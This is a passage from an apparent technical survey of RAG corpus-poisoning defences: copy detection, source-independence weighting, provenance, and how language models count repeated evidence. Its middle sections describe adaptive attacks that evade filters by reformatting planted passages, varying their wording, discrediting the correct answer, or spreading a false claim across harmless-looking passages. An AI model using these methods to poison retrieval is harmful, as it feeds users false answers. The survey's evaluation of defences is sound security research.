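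The filter merged 62% of the pairs that came from different memos but had similar wording, and separated 85% of the pairs that came from the same memo but had different wording. At every other similarity threshold, at least one of these error rates was 85% or higher.

However, the program wrote the explanations without seeing the memos or the estimates, so the wording contained no clue to where the reports came from, and the filter had little chance of doing well. The test shows what happens when someone controls the wording, as Lee and Kim's attacker does, but it does not measure how well similarity identifies copies in ordinary text. Bara accepts that similarity can be a useful clue, and GuardRAG's results against attackers who did not hide the similarity between their texts support this.

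### Detecting copies from shared errors

Database researchers have used the mistakes that sources share as a better clue to copying. Berti-Equille and colleagues compare the method to a teacher checking a multiple-choice quiz. Two pupils who give the same wrong answers have probably copied, since the same correct answers could just mean that both studied.

A table of five researchers' employers illustrates the problem. With three independent sources, a vote gets four of the five employers right and ties on the last. When two more sources copy the least accurate of the three, one of them with a small change, the vote gets three of the five wrong.

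A calculation shows why errors are so informative. Suppose two sites each answer 80% of questions correctly, and every question has ten equally likely wrong answers. The table compares two independent sites with a pair in which one copies a fifth of its answers from the other:

| Observation on one question | Independent sites | One site copies a fifth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both give the correct answer | 64.0% | 67.2% | 1.05 |
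| Both give the same wrong answer | 0.4% | 4.3% | 10.8 |

Each shared correct answer raises the odds of copying by 5%, while each shared error multiplies them by almost 11. *Data Fusion* (2015) builds a full Bayesian method on this reasoning. In its model, the probability of copying rises when shared errors replace shared correct answers, and falls as the sources differ on more items.

The method needs to know which answers are wrong, which is what the vote was supposed to establish. If the system accepts the Pacific as correct, the error shared by the attacker's sites looks like a shared correct answer and raises little suspicion. The method also needs many answers from each source, but a site that an attacker creates for one question may offer only one answer.

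Copy detection can also misjudge honest sources. Berti-Equille and colleagues note that two sources may look independent when one copies only part of the other's material, rearranges it or updates it late. A slow but independent source may look like a copier.

Sources can also share errors without copying. *Fusing Data with Correlations* (2015) gives the example of programs that extract facts from text and make the same kinds of mistake. A copy detector may wrongly classify this as copying and lower the probability of true facts. Shared errors could also arise in RAG if one language model misreads several independent passages in the same way. The paper's exact method accounts for such correlations, but its formula has too many terms to compute when there are many sources.

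### Discounting passages with a common origin

If a system knows which passages share an origin, it can reduce their combined weight without discarding any of them. Wu (2026), in *Split the Labor*, proposes sorting sources into blocks by author, document lineage or some other upstream link. Each source contributes a log-likelihood ratio, a measure of how much its answer should change the odds. The system adds up the contributions within a block and multiplies the sum by

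κ = 1 / (1 + ρ(b − 1))

where b is the number of sources in the block. With six Pacific passages in one block and ρ = 0.9, κ is 0.18, so the block has about the weight of 1.1 passages. This is the effective number of sources again, applied to each block separately. It avoids penalising independent sources merely because the list is long.

Wu calls the discount a heuristic and does not claim it is exact for ρ between 0 and 1. He has not estimated ρ or tested the rule for forming blocks. The working system in the same paper still adds up weights that its developers set by hand, so its results do not show whether the discount works.

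The result also depends on correct grouping. Liu and colleagues measured the effect of grouping errors on four small language models. They presented four 40-word extracts from one source either as one record or as four, with the same words in the same order. Splitting the source into four records raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging extracts from four separate sources into one record lowered it by 9 to 32 points.

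A grouping error can therefore help the attacker. If the system misses the link between the attacker's sites, they gain weight, and if it wrongly links honest sites, the correct answer loses weight. Ordinary indexing might also give a source extra weight, since a long page split into four passages could influence the model more than the same page in one piece.

### Provenance records

A provenance record shows where a document came from, such as the agency report an article is based on. Such records would let a system form blocks without guessing from the text, though Bara identifies several limits.

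The records can be false. If independent sources receive more weight, anyone who runs several sites has a reason to hide the connection between them. A digital signature could confirm who published a record, but not whether the publisher had listed every source.

Truthful records can establish that two documents are linked, but they cannot establish independence, because they may miss a common cause. Two studies may use different datasets drawn from the same unrepresentative population, and two articles with no listed source in common may both depend on an unrecorded conversation.

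A language model that rewrites a page may correct or extend it from what it learned in training, so the new version has an origin that the record does not mention. Some publishers also have good reasons for secrecy, such as a journalist who wants to show that two reports have different informants without naming either. Bara suggests cryptographic proofs for this purpose but leaves their design, and the problem of false records, to later work.

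### How language models treat repeated evidence

Many RAG systems have no separate counting step, so the result depends on how the language model itself treats repetition.

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models on conflicting facts about fictional people, places and products. The models generally chose a fact from a government source over one from a social media user, but they all switched when the table containing the user's version appeared twice. Repeating one user's table produced a shift of 30 percentage points, nearly as much as adding an identical table from a second user (34 points). Putting both users' names above a single table produced a shift of only 6 points. The models were evidently responding to repeated text rather than to the number of sources.

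Telling models to ignore mere repetition helped, but usually didn't restore the original preferences. Fine-tuning one small model and telling it to consider credibility reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and other models do better. Kawada and Kellis found that most of the models they tested strongly discounted exact repetitions.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *GraphEcho*, examined a less obvious kind of repetition. In a graph of linked facts, a model may meet one observation as a result, a conclusion and a table entry. The table shows how likely three models considered a fictional claim to be true:

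| Model | One study, one path | One study, five paths | Five studies, one path each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 87.5% | 95.0% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.0% | 83.2% | 89.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 76.2% | 71.7% | 79.6% |

Qwen3-4B responded almost as strongly to five paths that led to one study as to five that led to separate studies. The other two models became slightly less confident when the paths led to one study and more confident when they led to five. That is closer to the right behaviour, although repetition is no reason to lower confidence.

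A model can recognise that sources share an origin without taking this into account. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* with medical papers, since one clinical trial often produces several. In one example, the claim is that the drug erenumab reduces migraines. The model first receives the main report of a trial called STRIVE and then either a later analysis of STRIVE or the report of a separate trial.

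When asked directly which paper came from an independent trial, GPT-5.5 was right all ten times. But when it assessed the evidence in a separate request, it counted the later STRIVE paper as independent confirmation all five times. The same happened with two other drug treatments. GPT-5.5 did not count exact repeats as independent confirmation, so a filter for copies would not have fixed the problem.

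An instruction to combine evidence by trial reduced these errors from four in five to none in each of two further examples. Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B still made the error every time when given the instruction. The results cover only five sets of papers, and the instruction came with labels identifying the trial, which web pages seldom provide.

In *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026), whether the evidence was independent shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 70 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.7's by 55 and GPT-6 Sol's by less than one. GPT-6 Sol almost always chose according to the sources' past accuracy, which may have left no room for independence to affect its choices. An attacker with a good record could exploit this.

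The newest models can do the calculation if they have the necessary information. Shao and colleagues wrote problems that described two sources with three reports each and stated every relevant probability, including the correlation. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each answered 2,976 problems, and all but three of their answers were within 0.001 of the exact one. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave three fully dependent reports nearly three times the weight of one report, although they should have had the same weight as one.

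When the prompt described the correlation in words and left out two other probabilities, Opus matched the exact answer in only 32% of cases and Sol in only 44%. The mismatches were not necessarily mistakes, because the prompt gave too little information to calculate that answer, and real passages give even less.

Whether telling a model to count each source once improves its accuracy depends on the model and on the correlation between reports from the same source, which the operator of a RAG system rarely knows. Opus and Sol followed this instruction perfectly and became less accurate whenever reports from the same source were not full copies, because they ignored real evidence. With fully independent reports, their average squared error rose by 0.044, about a third of the error a perfect reader would have made. The instruction made Haiku less accurate at correlations of 0 and 0.3 and more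 accurate at 0.6 and 1.

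## What happens when the attacker plans for the test

Most of the tests so far used attacks that were not designed for the defence being tested. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and shapes the passages to pass it. In other areas of machine learning, researchers used adaptive attacks to break seven of nine defences accepted at a single conference, and later thirteen more.

### TriShieldRAG

Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, recount that history and then break a defence of their own. It has three stages, which they expected to fail independently:

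1. A screen scores every document for suspicious features before it enters the collection. A copy of the target question adds 0.5 to the score, and the screen blocks any document that scores 0.5 or more.
2. A re-ranker gives each retrieved passage a trust score and drops those below 0.35.
3. Claude, Mistral Small and Llama 3.2 each read the remaining passages and answer the question. If at least two agree, their answer wins. Otherwise the system discards the least trusted third of the passages, retrieves again and holds one more vote.

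Mohanty and colleagues tested it with the passages that Zou and colleagues had published for PoisonedRAG, planting five per question and setting N at 5. They then repeated the test with the same passages in a different format. The attacker no longer copied the question into each passage, and gave it an ordinary title. These are the attack success rates:

| Dataset | Original format, no defence | Original format, TriShieldRAG | New format, no defence | New format, TriShieldRAG |
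|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 79% | 1% | 56% | 62% |
| HotpotQA | 89% | 10% | 86% | 85% |

In the original format, all 500 planted passages for Natural Questions scored exactly 0.5, just enough for the screen to block them. In the new format they scored between 0.10 and 0.31, and all 500 got through. The same happened on the other two corpora. Hardly any planted passages had reached the later stages in the original format, so those stages had contributed almost nothing to the original 1%.

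On Natural Questions, the change of format reduced the attack's success against the undefended system from 79% to 56%, presumably because passages without the question rank lower. Mohanty and colleagues nevertheless say that the attacker loses nothing by making the change. To get past the screen, the attacker therefore has to use a weaker attack, but the other two stages still fail to stop it.

The results vary a great deal between questions. For the Titanic question in the test set, where the attacker's answer is the Pacific, the attack in its original format fooled the undefended system in all four trials. In the new format it never worked, with or without TriShieldRAG. For the question of who proposed evolution in 1859, the undefended system resisted the reformatted attack every time, but TriShieldRAG answered "Albert Einstein" in all four trials.

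This attacker was weak because it wrote no new text and did not use the retriever's scores. Quan and colleagues designed a more capable attacker for RAGSentinel. It runs a copy of the filter with a substitute encoder and picks, from several candidate passages, the one closest to the honest consensus.

### How the trust score came to favour planted passages

The re-ranker calculates trust from three quantities between 0 and 1:

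trust = 0.45 · provenance + 0.35 · consistency + 0.20 · relevance

Provenance is a rating of the source, and consistency measures how many of a passage's words also appear in the other retrieved passages. Mohanty and colleagues first reasoned that honest passages would score higher on consistency as long as they were a majority, so planted passages would overtake them at a poison share of 0.5. In their measurements, this happened at 0.21 on Natural Questions, 0.25 on HotpotQA and 0.56 on MS MARCO.

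The score depends on shared words, whereas the original reasoning was based on the number of passages. Planted passages that all argue for one answer share more vocabulary than honest passages by different writers, so a minority of them can dominate the pool of words. MS MARCO is an exception because its passages are short web extracts full of stock phrases, so the honest ones also resemble each other. Mohanty and colleagues tried to predict the turning point from the average overlap within each group. They recorded a prediction of less than 0.214 for MS MARCO before measuring 0.558, and then withdrew the formula.

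The turning points are interpolated, since the share of planted passages in a list of five can only change in steps of 0.2. In practice, the consistency score starts to favour the attacker at two planted passages on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and at three on MS MARCO.

The provenance rating should have compensated for this, because the experiment gave the defence a large advantage. Every planted passage carried the source label "POISONED" and received a rating of 0.1, while ordinary passages received 0.5. That difference amounts to 0.18 points of trust. Mohanty and colleagues concede that the label is unrealistic, because the operator would already have to be able to identify the attacker's documents.

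When two in five passages on Natural Questions were planted, the planted passages had an average trust of 0.43 and the honest ones 0.55. Without the special label, the planted passages would have averaged 0.61 and ranked above the honest ones. Even with the label, their average trust stayed above the 0.35 cut-off on every corpus and at every share of planted passages, so the re-ranker probably let most of them through.

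### How the three models voted

To test the last two stages separately, Mohanty and colleagues built lists of five with a fixed number of reformatted planted passages, using all 100 Natural Questions items. Agreement is the average share of the vote that went to the winning answer, weighted by trust in each model:

| Planted passages among five | Poison share f | Attack success | Agreement | Questions on which the system discarded an honest passage |
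|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2% | 0.94 | 11 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 13% | 0.92 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 42% | 0.90 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 60% | 0.84 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 81% | 0.84 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 99% | 0.96 | 0 |

The models agreed more when the passages matched and less when they conflicted, whether the passages were true or false. Agreement was highest when every passage was planted and the attack succeeded on 99% of questions, but it was almost as high (0.94) with no planted passages, when nearly all the attacks failed. An operator therefore cannot tell from a score of 0.95 whether a list is clean or completely poisoned. Mohanty and colleagues conclude that agreement is anti-correlated with correctness, which is too strong because agreement was high in both cases.

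It is less clear why TriShieldRAG did worse than no defence on Natural Questions. Mohanty and colleagues explain this by saying that the models disagree and the system then discards the least trusted passages, which are the honest ones. This does not fit the last column of the table, which shows that the system never discarded an honest passage when three or more passages were planted. Honest passages also had higher average trust than planted ones in every mixed list.

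The choice of models may be a better explanation. The undefended system used one model, while TriShieldRAG used three. On several questions Claude gave the correct answer or pointed out the conflict, but the two smaller models outvoted it.

### Independent models and independent passages

RobustRAG also uses voting, but the votes are the answers that one model gives after reading each passage alone. The two kinds of voting protect against different errors.

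TriShieldRAG takes a vote among three models from different vendors. Because the models differ in training data and weaknesses, the vote can correct a misreading that only one of them makes. But all three receive the same passages, so the vote cannot correct an error in the passages themselves. When two of the five passages were planted, the attack succeeded on 42% of questions.

When the passages are isolated, two planted passages can affect only two of the five answers. But the single model may misread several passages in the same way, an error that a mixed panel of models could catch. A system could use both methods by giving each isolated passage to more than one model.

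Neither RobustRAG nor TriShieldRAG ensures that the passages come from independent sources. If one party wrote three of the five passages, it controls three votes in RobustRAG and supplies most of the text that every model reads in TriShieldRAG.

### Cordon-MAS

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon-MAS*, start from the finding that a model can notice a contradiction and still repeat the false claim. In their tests, telling a model to look for contradictions reduced attack success only from 34% to 24%. Their system therefore never shows the retrieved text to the model that writes the answer. It divides the work among four steps:

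1. An extractor reads the passages and turns them into short claims, each with a subject, a relation and an object.
2. An auditor gives each claim a risk score and rejects it if the score exceeds 0.65. Claims at 0.45 or below pass, and the system leaves out those in between.
3. A gate decides whether the remaining claims are sufficient to answer the question.
4. A writer composes the answer from those claims alone.

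The risk score is

R = I · (1 − S)

S is a claim's support, the share of claims about the same subject in other documents that agree with it. I is the claim's influence, or how much the answer changes if the system removes it. An isolated claim that determines the answer gets a high score, so the score is suited to detecting an attack with one planted passage. Like a support threshold, the score also penalizes true facts that appear in only one document.

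Suppose each passage in the Titanic list is a separate document with one claim. A Pacific claim agrees with five of the other nine (S = 0.56) and a North Atlantic claim with three (S = 0.33). If each claim had the maximum influence of 1, the Pacific claims would score 0.44 and pass, while the correct North Atlantic claims would score 0.67 and fail. In practice, removing one of several matching claims would hardly change the answer, so every claim would have little influence and would probably pass. Repeating a claim therefore helps the attacker by both raising S and lowering I.

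Cordon-MAS lowered average attack success from 27.5% to 2.1% across five datasets with 50 questions or slightly fewer each. The rate with RobustRAG was 14.3%. Part of the reduction with Cordon-MAS comes from declining to answer, which it did on 40% of questions even when there was no attack.

Yu and colleagues then designed three attacks on the auditor. False claims that imitated the form of honest ones passed the audit 31.5% of the time, and attacks that planted contradictory evidence passed 57.3% of the time. Planted passages that corroborated one another passed most often, at 70.3%, and 63.3% got through the whole pipeline. The published attack success rates for this last method are much lower, at 8% on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and 10% on Natural Questions. But Yu and colleagues estimated these rates by scaling other results rather than by judging the answers.

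In a larger test on a new sample of 100 SciFact questions, the attack success rate with the same auditor was 46.9%, compared with 2.0% on the original 50. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to the new sample, in which the system retrieved more planted passages and those passages agreed with each other more often. The auditor approved nearly all the planted claims that the extractor passed to it.

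### The model's own knowledge as an outside witness

The original auditor's instructions were to ignore world knowledge. Yu and colleagues reversed this in a second version, which also rates each claim's plausibility from 0 to 1. A claim rated below 0.3 receives a risk score of at least 0.7, so the auditor rejects it no matter how many passages support it. On the same 100 SciFact questions, attack success was 65.3% with no defense, 46.9% with the original auditor, and 26.5% with the second version, which approved 35% of the planted claims.

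An attacker who edits the collection cannot change what a model already learned in training, so that knowledge can serve as independent evidence. Using it partly avoids the impossibility result, which applies to rules that use only the retrieved reports. Within Cordon-MAS, only this knowledge could provide grounds to reject a false claim that every retrieved passage supports.

The model's own knowledge can't expose a planted claim about a subject it has no knowledge of. If a planted page says a small firm was founded in 1998 and the correct date is 2001, both dates are plausible. Claims about a company's internal files or recent events present the same problem. Yu and colleagues' results with a version of CorruptRAG that plants five passages per question are consistent with this. Despite the plausibility check, the attack succeeded on 26% of SciFact questions, but on none of the 50 from Natural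 Questions, which ask about better-known facts. However, 90% of the attacks on Natural Questions failed even without the defense.

A model's memory can also be out of date. Mohanty and colleagues used a test question about the oldest man elected president of the United States, for which the benchmark gives Ronald Reagan as the correct answer, although Joe Biden was older when he won in 2020. A model whose memory matches the benchmark might reject an accurate page about Biden as implausible. CorruptRAG exploits the same uncertainty by presenting the correct answer as outdated. A model that checks only its memory cannot tell a false update from a real one, and if it rejects all updates, it loses much of the benefit of retrieval.

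Attackers can target the model's memory directly, as DenialRAG does by denying the answer the model is likely to have memorized. Zhurekbay and colleagues tested it against systems that included AstuteRAG, which relies partly on that memory. The model may also have learned the attacker's claim in training, if a network of sites published it before the developers collected their data.

### Divide and Doubt

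Two attacks published in September 2026 are each split across several passages. The first, *Divide and Doubt* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026), is designed to get past defences that compare passages with one another. It plants five passages per question. Four support the attacker's answer in different styles and for different reasons, so they do not form a tight cluster. The fifth casts doubt on the evidence for the correct answer without naming that answer. In the version described here, the attacker has no access to the retriever and gets no feedback from the defence.

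Chen and colleagues tested the attack on an undefended system and eight defences, using 100 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions. Three small open-weight models wrote the answers: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. A reply counted as a success only if it contained the attacker's answer and not the correct one. The table gives averages over the three models, with PoisonedRAG first and Divide and Doubt second:

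| Defence | What it relies on | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% / 91% | 90% / 88% |
| InstructRAG | Explaining which passages are useful | 79% / 81% | 76% / 84% |
| TrustRAG | Clustering, then the model's own assessment | 2% / 29% | 4% / 18% |
| SeCon-RAG | Clustering and conflict checks | 2% / 26% | 4% / 19% |
| RAGuard | Predictability of the text and similarity to the question | 6% / 64% | 58% / 81% |
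| RobustRAG, keywords | Voting over isolated passages | 68% / 70% | 50% / 45% |
| AstuteRAG | The model's own knowledge | 48% / 63% | 32% / 38% |
| ReliabilityRAG | Contradiction test | 93% / 92% | 92% / 91% |
| RAGDefender | Grouping similar passages | 92% / 91% | 82% / 83% |

The new attack gained most against the two clustering defences and RAGuard. Its passages had an average embedding similarity of 0.71 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.90 for PoisonedRAG. In a separate test with Qwen, Chen and colleagues removed the limits on shared wording. The share of planted passages that survived the clustering filter fell from 90.5% to 42.9%, and attack success against TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG fell from 43.6% to 26.5%. Success without a defence hardly changed, which suggests that varied wording helped the passages get past the filter but did little to make them more convincing.

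Even when nine in ten planted passages passed the filter, these attacks succeeded on fewer than half of the questions. The later checks in TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG must have stopped many of the attacks that failed. The doubting passage had a smaller effect, adding about 7 percentage points on average across the nine systems compared with one more supporting passage.

The test behind this table left ReliabilityRAG and RAGDefender, the filter of Kim and colleagues, almost no honest passages to select, so their poor results do not show that they are useless. The attacker planted as many passages as the system retrieved, and in a related run on HotpotQA, 98% of the planted passages reached the list. ReliabilityRAG's guarantee requires an honest majority, so these results do not contradict it. TrustRAG probably did well against PoisonedRAG because it could discard the whole cluster and let the model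 answer from memory. It is still unknown how Divide and Doubt would perform against a contradiction test if its passages filled only three or four of every ten retrieved places.

### Micro-Collaborative Poisoning

*Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and Praça, 2026) describes the other attack, which spreads a false claim over five passages that each look harmless. This is meant to make the attack hard to spot by inspecting documents one at a time. About 80% of each passage is ordinary background. The rest does one small part of the task, such as making the false answer seem more natural, and only some passages state that answer openly.

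Pereira and colleagues ran the attack in 108 configurations, with two datasets, three retrievers, three list lengths, three database arrangements and two answering models. They did not test it on any consensus test or filter. Their regression estimates how much each choice changed the attack success rate:

| Change in the system | Effect on attack success (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Poisoning the second database as well as the first | +11.0 |
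| Using gpt-oss-120b instead of Llama 4 Scout | +8.8 |
| Retrieving five passages instead of two | +7.6 |
| Using a graph-based retriever instead of keyword search | −6.4 |
| Adding a second database | −8.4 |

This attack needs several of its passages to appear together, so a longer list helps it. The second database contained the same documents as the first, so it protected the system only while it remained unpoisoned. If the attacker poisoned both, the two effects add up to an increase of 2.6 points over a single poisoned database.

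Pereira and colleagues also devised a score for how visibly poisoned a document is, and most segments of the new passages scored as normal. This is weaker evidence of stealth than it seems, because the score gives the most points to sentences that state the false claim, and an attack that often leaves the claim unstated will score low. A filter that looks for other signs might detect these passages better.

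The same property may weaken the attack against voting. When a model reads each passage alone, passages that only hint at the false answer should mostly yield "I don't know", so the attacker gets fewer votes than passages. ReliabilityRAG would drop these passages for the same reason. The attack seems better suited to systems that put all the passages into one prompt, where the hints can add up.

### Attacks compared with defences

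In the table below, M marks a measured result and I marks an inference from how the defence works. Percentages are attack success rates. Those for clustering filters, isolated voting, contradiction tests and the model's own knowledge come from Chen and colleagues' tests, in which planted passages could fill the whole list. They show the range across the two datasets. The entries for single passages are based on Zhurekbay and colleagues' finding that every defence they tried failed against some attacks in some settings. All entries for origin caps and for Micro-Collaborative Poisoning are inferred.

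| Defence | Similar passages for one false claim | Deliberately varied passages | One passage that discredits the correct answer | False claim spread over harmless passages | True but one-sided passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering or similarity filter | M: 2–4% | M: 18–29% | M: fails in some settings | I: probably fails | M: MMR reduces the slant |
| Origin cap | I: helps if they share a site | I: helps if they share a site | I: fails | I: helps if they share a site | I: helps if they share a site |
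| Stance quota | I: may give the false claim equal space | I: may give the false claim equal space | I: may admit it | I: depends on the stance labels | M: removes most of the slant |
| Vote over isolated passages | M: 50–68% | M: 45–70% | M: fails in some settings | I: probably resists | I: favours the larger side |
| Contradiction test | M: 92–93% | M: 91–92% | I: resists if enough honest passages answer | I: probably resists | I: favours the larger side |
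| Audit by cross-source support (Cordon-MAS) | M: 2% and 47% on two SciFact samples | I: probably fails if they agree | I: resists if the claim has no other support | I: uncertain | I: fails |
| Several models reading one list (TriShieldRAG) | M: 62% and 85% after reformatting | I: fails | I: fails | I: fails | I: fails |
| Model's own knowledge (AstuteRAG) | M: 32–48% | M: 38–63% | M: fails in some settings | I: helps with familiar facts | I: little help, since the claims are true |

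## What the defences cost in recall and latency

A defence runs on every question, though most questions are probably not under attack. Even without an attack, it can discard passages needed to answer the question, and it usually adds processing before the user gets an answer.

Recall is the share of useful passages that reach the language model, counting only honest passages that contain something the answer needs. Accuracy can change independently of recall. GuardRAG deleted every relevant passage about the town of Macungie, so recall was zero, but the model still answered correctly from memory. A model can also read every useful passage and still answer wrongly because it follows a planted one. Recall is the better guide to how a defence will perform on a company's own files, where the model's memory cannot make up for a lost passage.

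### How each mechanism loses useful passages

Suppose a manufacturer's website has six useful passages on replacing a part, one for each step. A cap of two passages per site reduces recall to 33% and leaves four steps out of the answer. If all six passages repeated the same fact, recall would fall just as far, but the answer would not be affected. If the corpus is a single company wiki, a cap by site leaves the model with only two passages in total.

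A support threshold reduces recall most for claims with a single source, such as a small firm's founding date. If the system requires two sources, recall for these claims falls from 100% to zero, and retrieving more passages does not help.

A diversity penalty can replace a useful passage with a less relevant one. Suppose a user asks how many lifeboats the *Titanic* launched and how many people they could hold. One passage gives the number launched and has already been selected. A second gives the capacity and has a relevance of 0.80 and a similarity of 0.75 to the first. With λ = 0.5, its MMR score is 0.400 − 0.375 = 0.025, so the passage about the ship's dinner menus, which scored 0.125 in the earlier example, would be selected next.

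### Diversity in clean and repetitive collections

Brouillette, Kagabo and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Balance*, measured how often this happens. Each HotpotQA question in their test needs two passages, and each method selected five from a pool of about 100 candidates. Qwen3.8-27B wrote the answers. They also tested their own method, RNG-Score, which penalises a passage if a more relevant passage lies close to it. These are the results on the original pools, which contain few near-duplicates:

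| Selection method | Recall | Answers that exactly match the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance only | 74.8% | 50.8% |
| MMR, λ = 0.9 | 74.1% | 50.3% |
| MMR, λ = 0.7 | 69.2% | 47.6% |
| MMR, λ = 0.5 | 55.6% | 41.6% |
| Determinantal point process | 65.6% | 45.9% |
| RNG-Score, tuned | 75.1% | 50.9% |

At the common default of λ = 0.5, MMR lowered recall by 19 percentage points and accuracy by 9. Accuracy probably fell less because the model could answer some questions from memory or from one of the two passages.

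Answering one question required the articles "1925 Birthday Honours" and "George V". Ranking by relevance returned the honours lists for five different years but not "George V". MMR avoided the repetition but filled the free places with articles such as "Edward VII" and "Julius Meinl V", so it also missed "George V", while RNG-Score retrieved both required articles.

MMR still lowered recall when a reranker ran first. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, another set of questions that need several passages, recall was 90.6% with the reranker alone and 71.0% when MMR followed it. The worst result was on ArguAna, where the task is to find the counter-argument to a given argument. MMR's score on a ranking measure fell from 38.3 to 0.2 out of 100, because the right passage lies next to the query in embedding space and any preference for spread-out passages pushes it off the list.

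The results reversed when the pools contained many near-duplicates. Brouillette and colleagues made copies of passages with the sentences in a different order and kept the size of each pool fixed. They also tested a rule that uses MMR only when the top five passages contain too few distinct ones. Coverage in this table is like recall but ignores needed passages that were never in the pool. Each cell gives coverage, then exact-match accuracy:

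| Policy | Original pools | Pools with the most copies |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance only | 78.7% / 50.8% | 52.6% / 41.7% |
| MMR, λ = 0.7 | 72.8% / 47.6% | 74.6% / 47.8% |
| MMR only when needed | 78.7% / 50.8% | 74.3% / 47.8% |

MMR began to help when between 0.12% and 0.30% of the pairs in a pool were near-duplicates, depending on the dataset and the encoder. In a pool of 100 passages, that is only about 6 to 15 of the 4,950 pairs. The test was deliberately harsh, since half of the copies came from passages that the question needed. Overlapping chunks, which many real systems create when they split documents, had a smaller effect. At the heaviest overlap, MMR raised coverage from 75.0% to 76.6% on HotpotQA, but from 73.2% to 85.0% on the similar MuSiQue dataset.

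Lu and Sidiropoulos found modest gains from diversification on questions whose answer is a list. They used Llama 3.1 8B and an F1 score that falls if the model lists wrong items or omits right ones. With 25 passages, ranking by relevance scored 18.2%, MMR with a 0.9 weight on relevance scored 18.6%, and their own selection method scored 19.1%. With 50 passages, their method beat relevance ranking by only 0.2 points, and MMR scored slightly lower than relevance ranking. Stronger diversification clearly lowered scores. At a weight of 0.6 and 25 passages, MMR scored 13.3% and a determinantal point process scored 8.4%. Lu and Sidiropoulos attribute the small gains to the fact that Wikipedia contains little repetition, which fits the results of Brouillette and colleagues.

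The rule for switching MMR on takes little computation and loses almost nothing on clean HotpotQA pools, but it would be a poor defence against planted passages. It calculates an effective number of distinct passages, which is 1 for a list of copies and 5 for five passages with nothing in common. It diversifies only if this number is below the number of pieces of evidence the question needs. A question about where the *Titanic* sank needs one piece, and the effective number is never below 1, so the rule would never act. It would also miss reworded attacks on questions that need two pieces. Five planted passages written by one person, with a similarity of 0.55 to one another, count as about 3.2 distinct passages, so the rule would not diversify.

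### Changes to the list without an attack

When no malicious passages had been planted, TriShieldRAG's disagreement rule discarded a legitimate passage on 11 of 100 questions. Mohanty and colleagues explain that the models often phrase the same fact differently, and the system counts this as disagreement.

The effect on accuracy is unclear. The system gave the attacker's answer on two of these 100 questions. In one place, Mohanty and colleagues attribute this to the discarded passages, and in another to the models' own error rate. Neither explanation is enough to determine how many correct answers were lost because of the rule. Comparing the meaning of the answers, as ReliabilityRAG does, would probably prevent many of the false alarms.

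Stance balancing also changes the retrieved list when there is no attack, but in the test by Yang and colleagues it improved coverage of the relevant arguments with little change in accuracy. It can raise recall on contested questions because it adds useful arguments from a side that was missing.

### Fast search and the poison share

Comparing a question with every passage in a large collection is slow, so many systems use an approximate search that checks only some of the passages. The index that Mohanty and colleagues built for Natural Questions sorts 2.7 million passages into 6,550 cells and searches only the cells nearest to the question. Search recall is the share of the top five passages from a full search that the approximate search also finds, whether or not they are useful. Searching one cell gave a recall of 72%, searching 16 gave 98%, and searching more brought no further improvement.

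A fast search can favour the attacker. Planted passages lie close to the question by design, so the search will usually find them even when it misses some honest ones. If it finds all m planted passages and a share r of the honest ones, the poison share becomes

f = m / (m + r · (N − m))

With one planted passage in a list of five and a search recall of r = 0.72, the planted share is 1 / (1 + 0.72 × 4) = 0.258. Mohanty and colleagues report 0.263, which corresponds to a search recall of 70%. Both figures are above the expected 0.20 and above 0.214, the point at which TriShieldRAG's consistency score began to favour planted passages on this dataset. At 98% search recall, the share is 0.203.

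The effect is larger when the attacker is close to a majority. With four planted passages in ten, honest passages lose their majority once search recall falls below 4/6, or 67%.

The formula assumes that missed passages are not replaced. Search software normally replaces them with the next passages it finds, so the list would still have five passages and the poison share would stay at 0.20. But the replacements are less relevant and may not contain the answer. If the vote leaves out passages without an answer, the attacker gains about as much as if the missed passages had not been replaced.

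Mohanty and colleagues also warn that an operator who tunes an index only for speed could pass the 0.214 threshold without any injected passages. That cannot be right, because the formula gives a poison share of zero when m is zero.

### Model calls and waiting time

The number of model calls largely determines what a defence costs the operator. How long the user waits depends more on how many of those calls have to happen one after another. The table gives the work for one question:

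| Method | Language model calls | Other work and measured times |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 1 | None |
| RNG-Score, choosing 5 of 100 candidates | 1 | 0.23 ms on one processor core |
| MMR, choosing 100 from about two million | 1 | More than 850 ms on a GPU |
| Stance quota | 1 | Classifying 20 passages: about 89 ms on a GPU or 954 ms on a CPU |
| RobustRAG, keywords | N + 1 (11 for N = 10) | Counting keywords |
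| ReliabilityRAG | N + 1 (11 for N = 10) | N(N − 1)/2 comparisons (45 for N = 10); milliseconds to search the subsets |
| ReliabilityRAG, 20 sampled groups | 21 | Up to 190 comparisons |
| PRA-RAG, all groups | 1, or 2 with a closed model | 120 groups for N = 10 and k = 3; 15,504 for N = 20 and k = 5 |
| TriShieldRAG | 3, or 6 after a disagreement | Scoring the passages |
| Cordon-MAS | 3 to 4, in sequence | Cross-checking claims |

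The two times for diversity methods differ so much mainly because the studies used different numbers of candidates. Lu and Sidiropoulos applied MMR to the whole collection, whereas Brouillette and colleagues reranked a shortlist. Lu and Sidiropoulos's own selection method took 40 to 180 ms on the same task as MMR. An operator who diversifies only a shortlist will hardly notice the delay.

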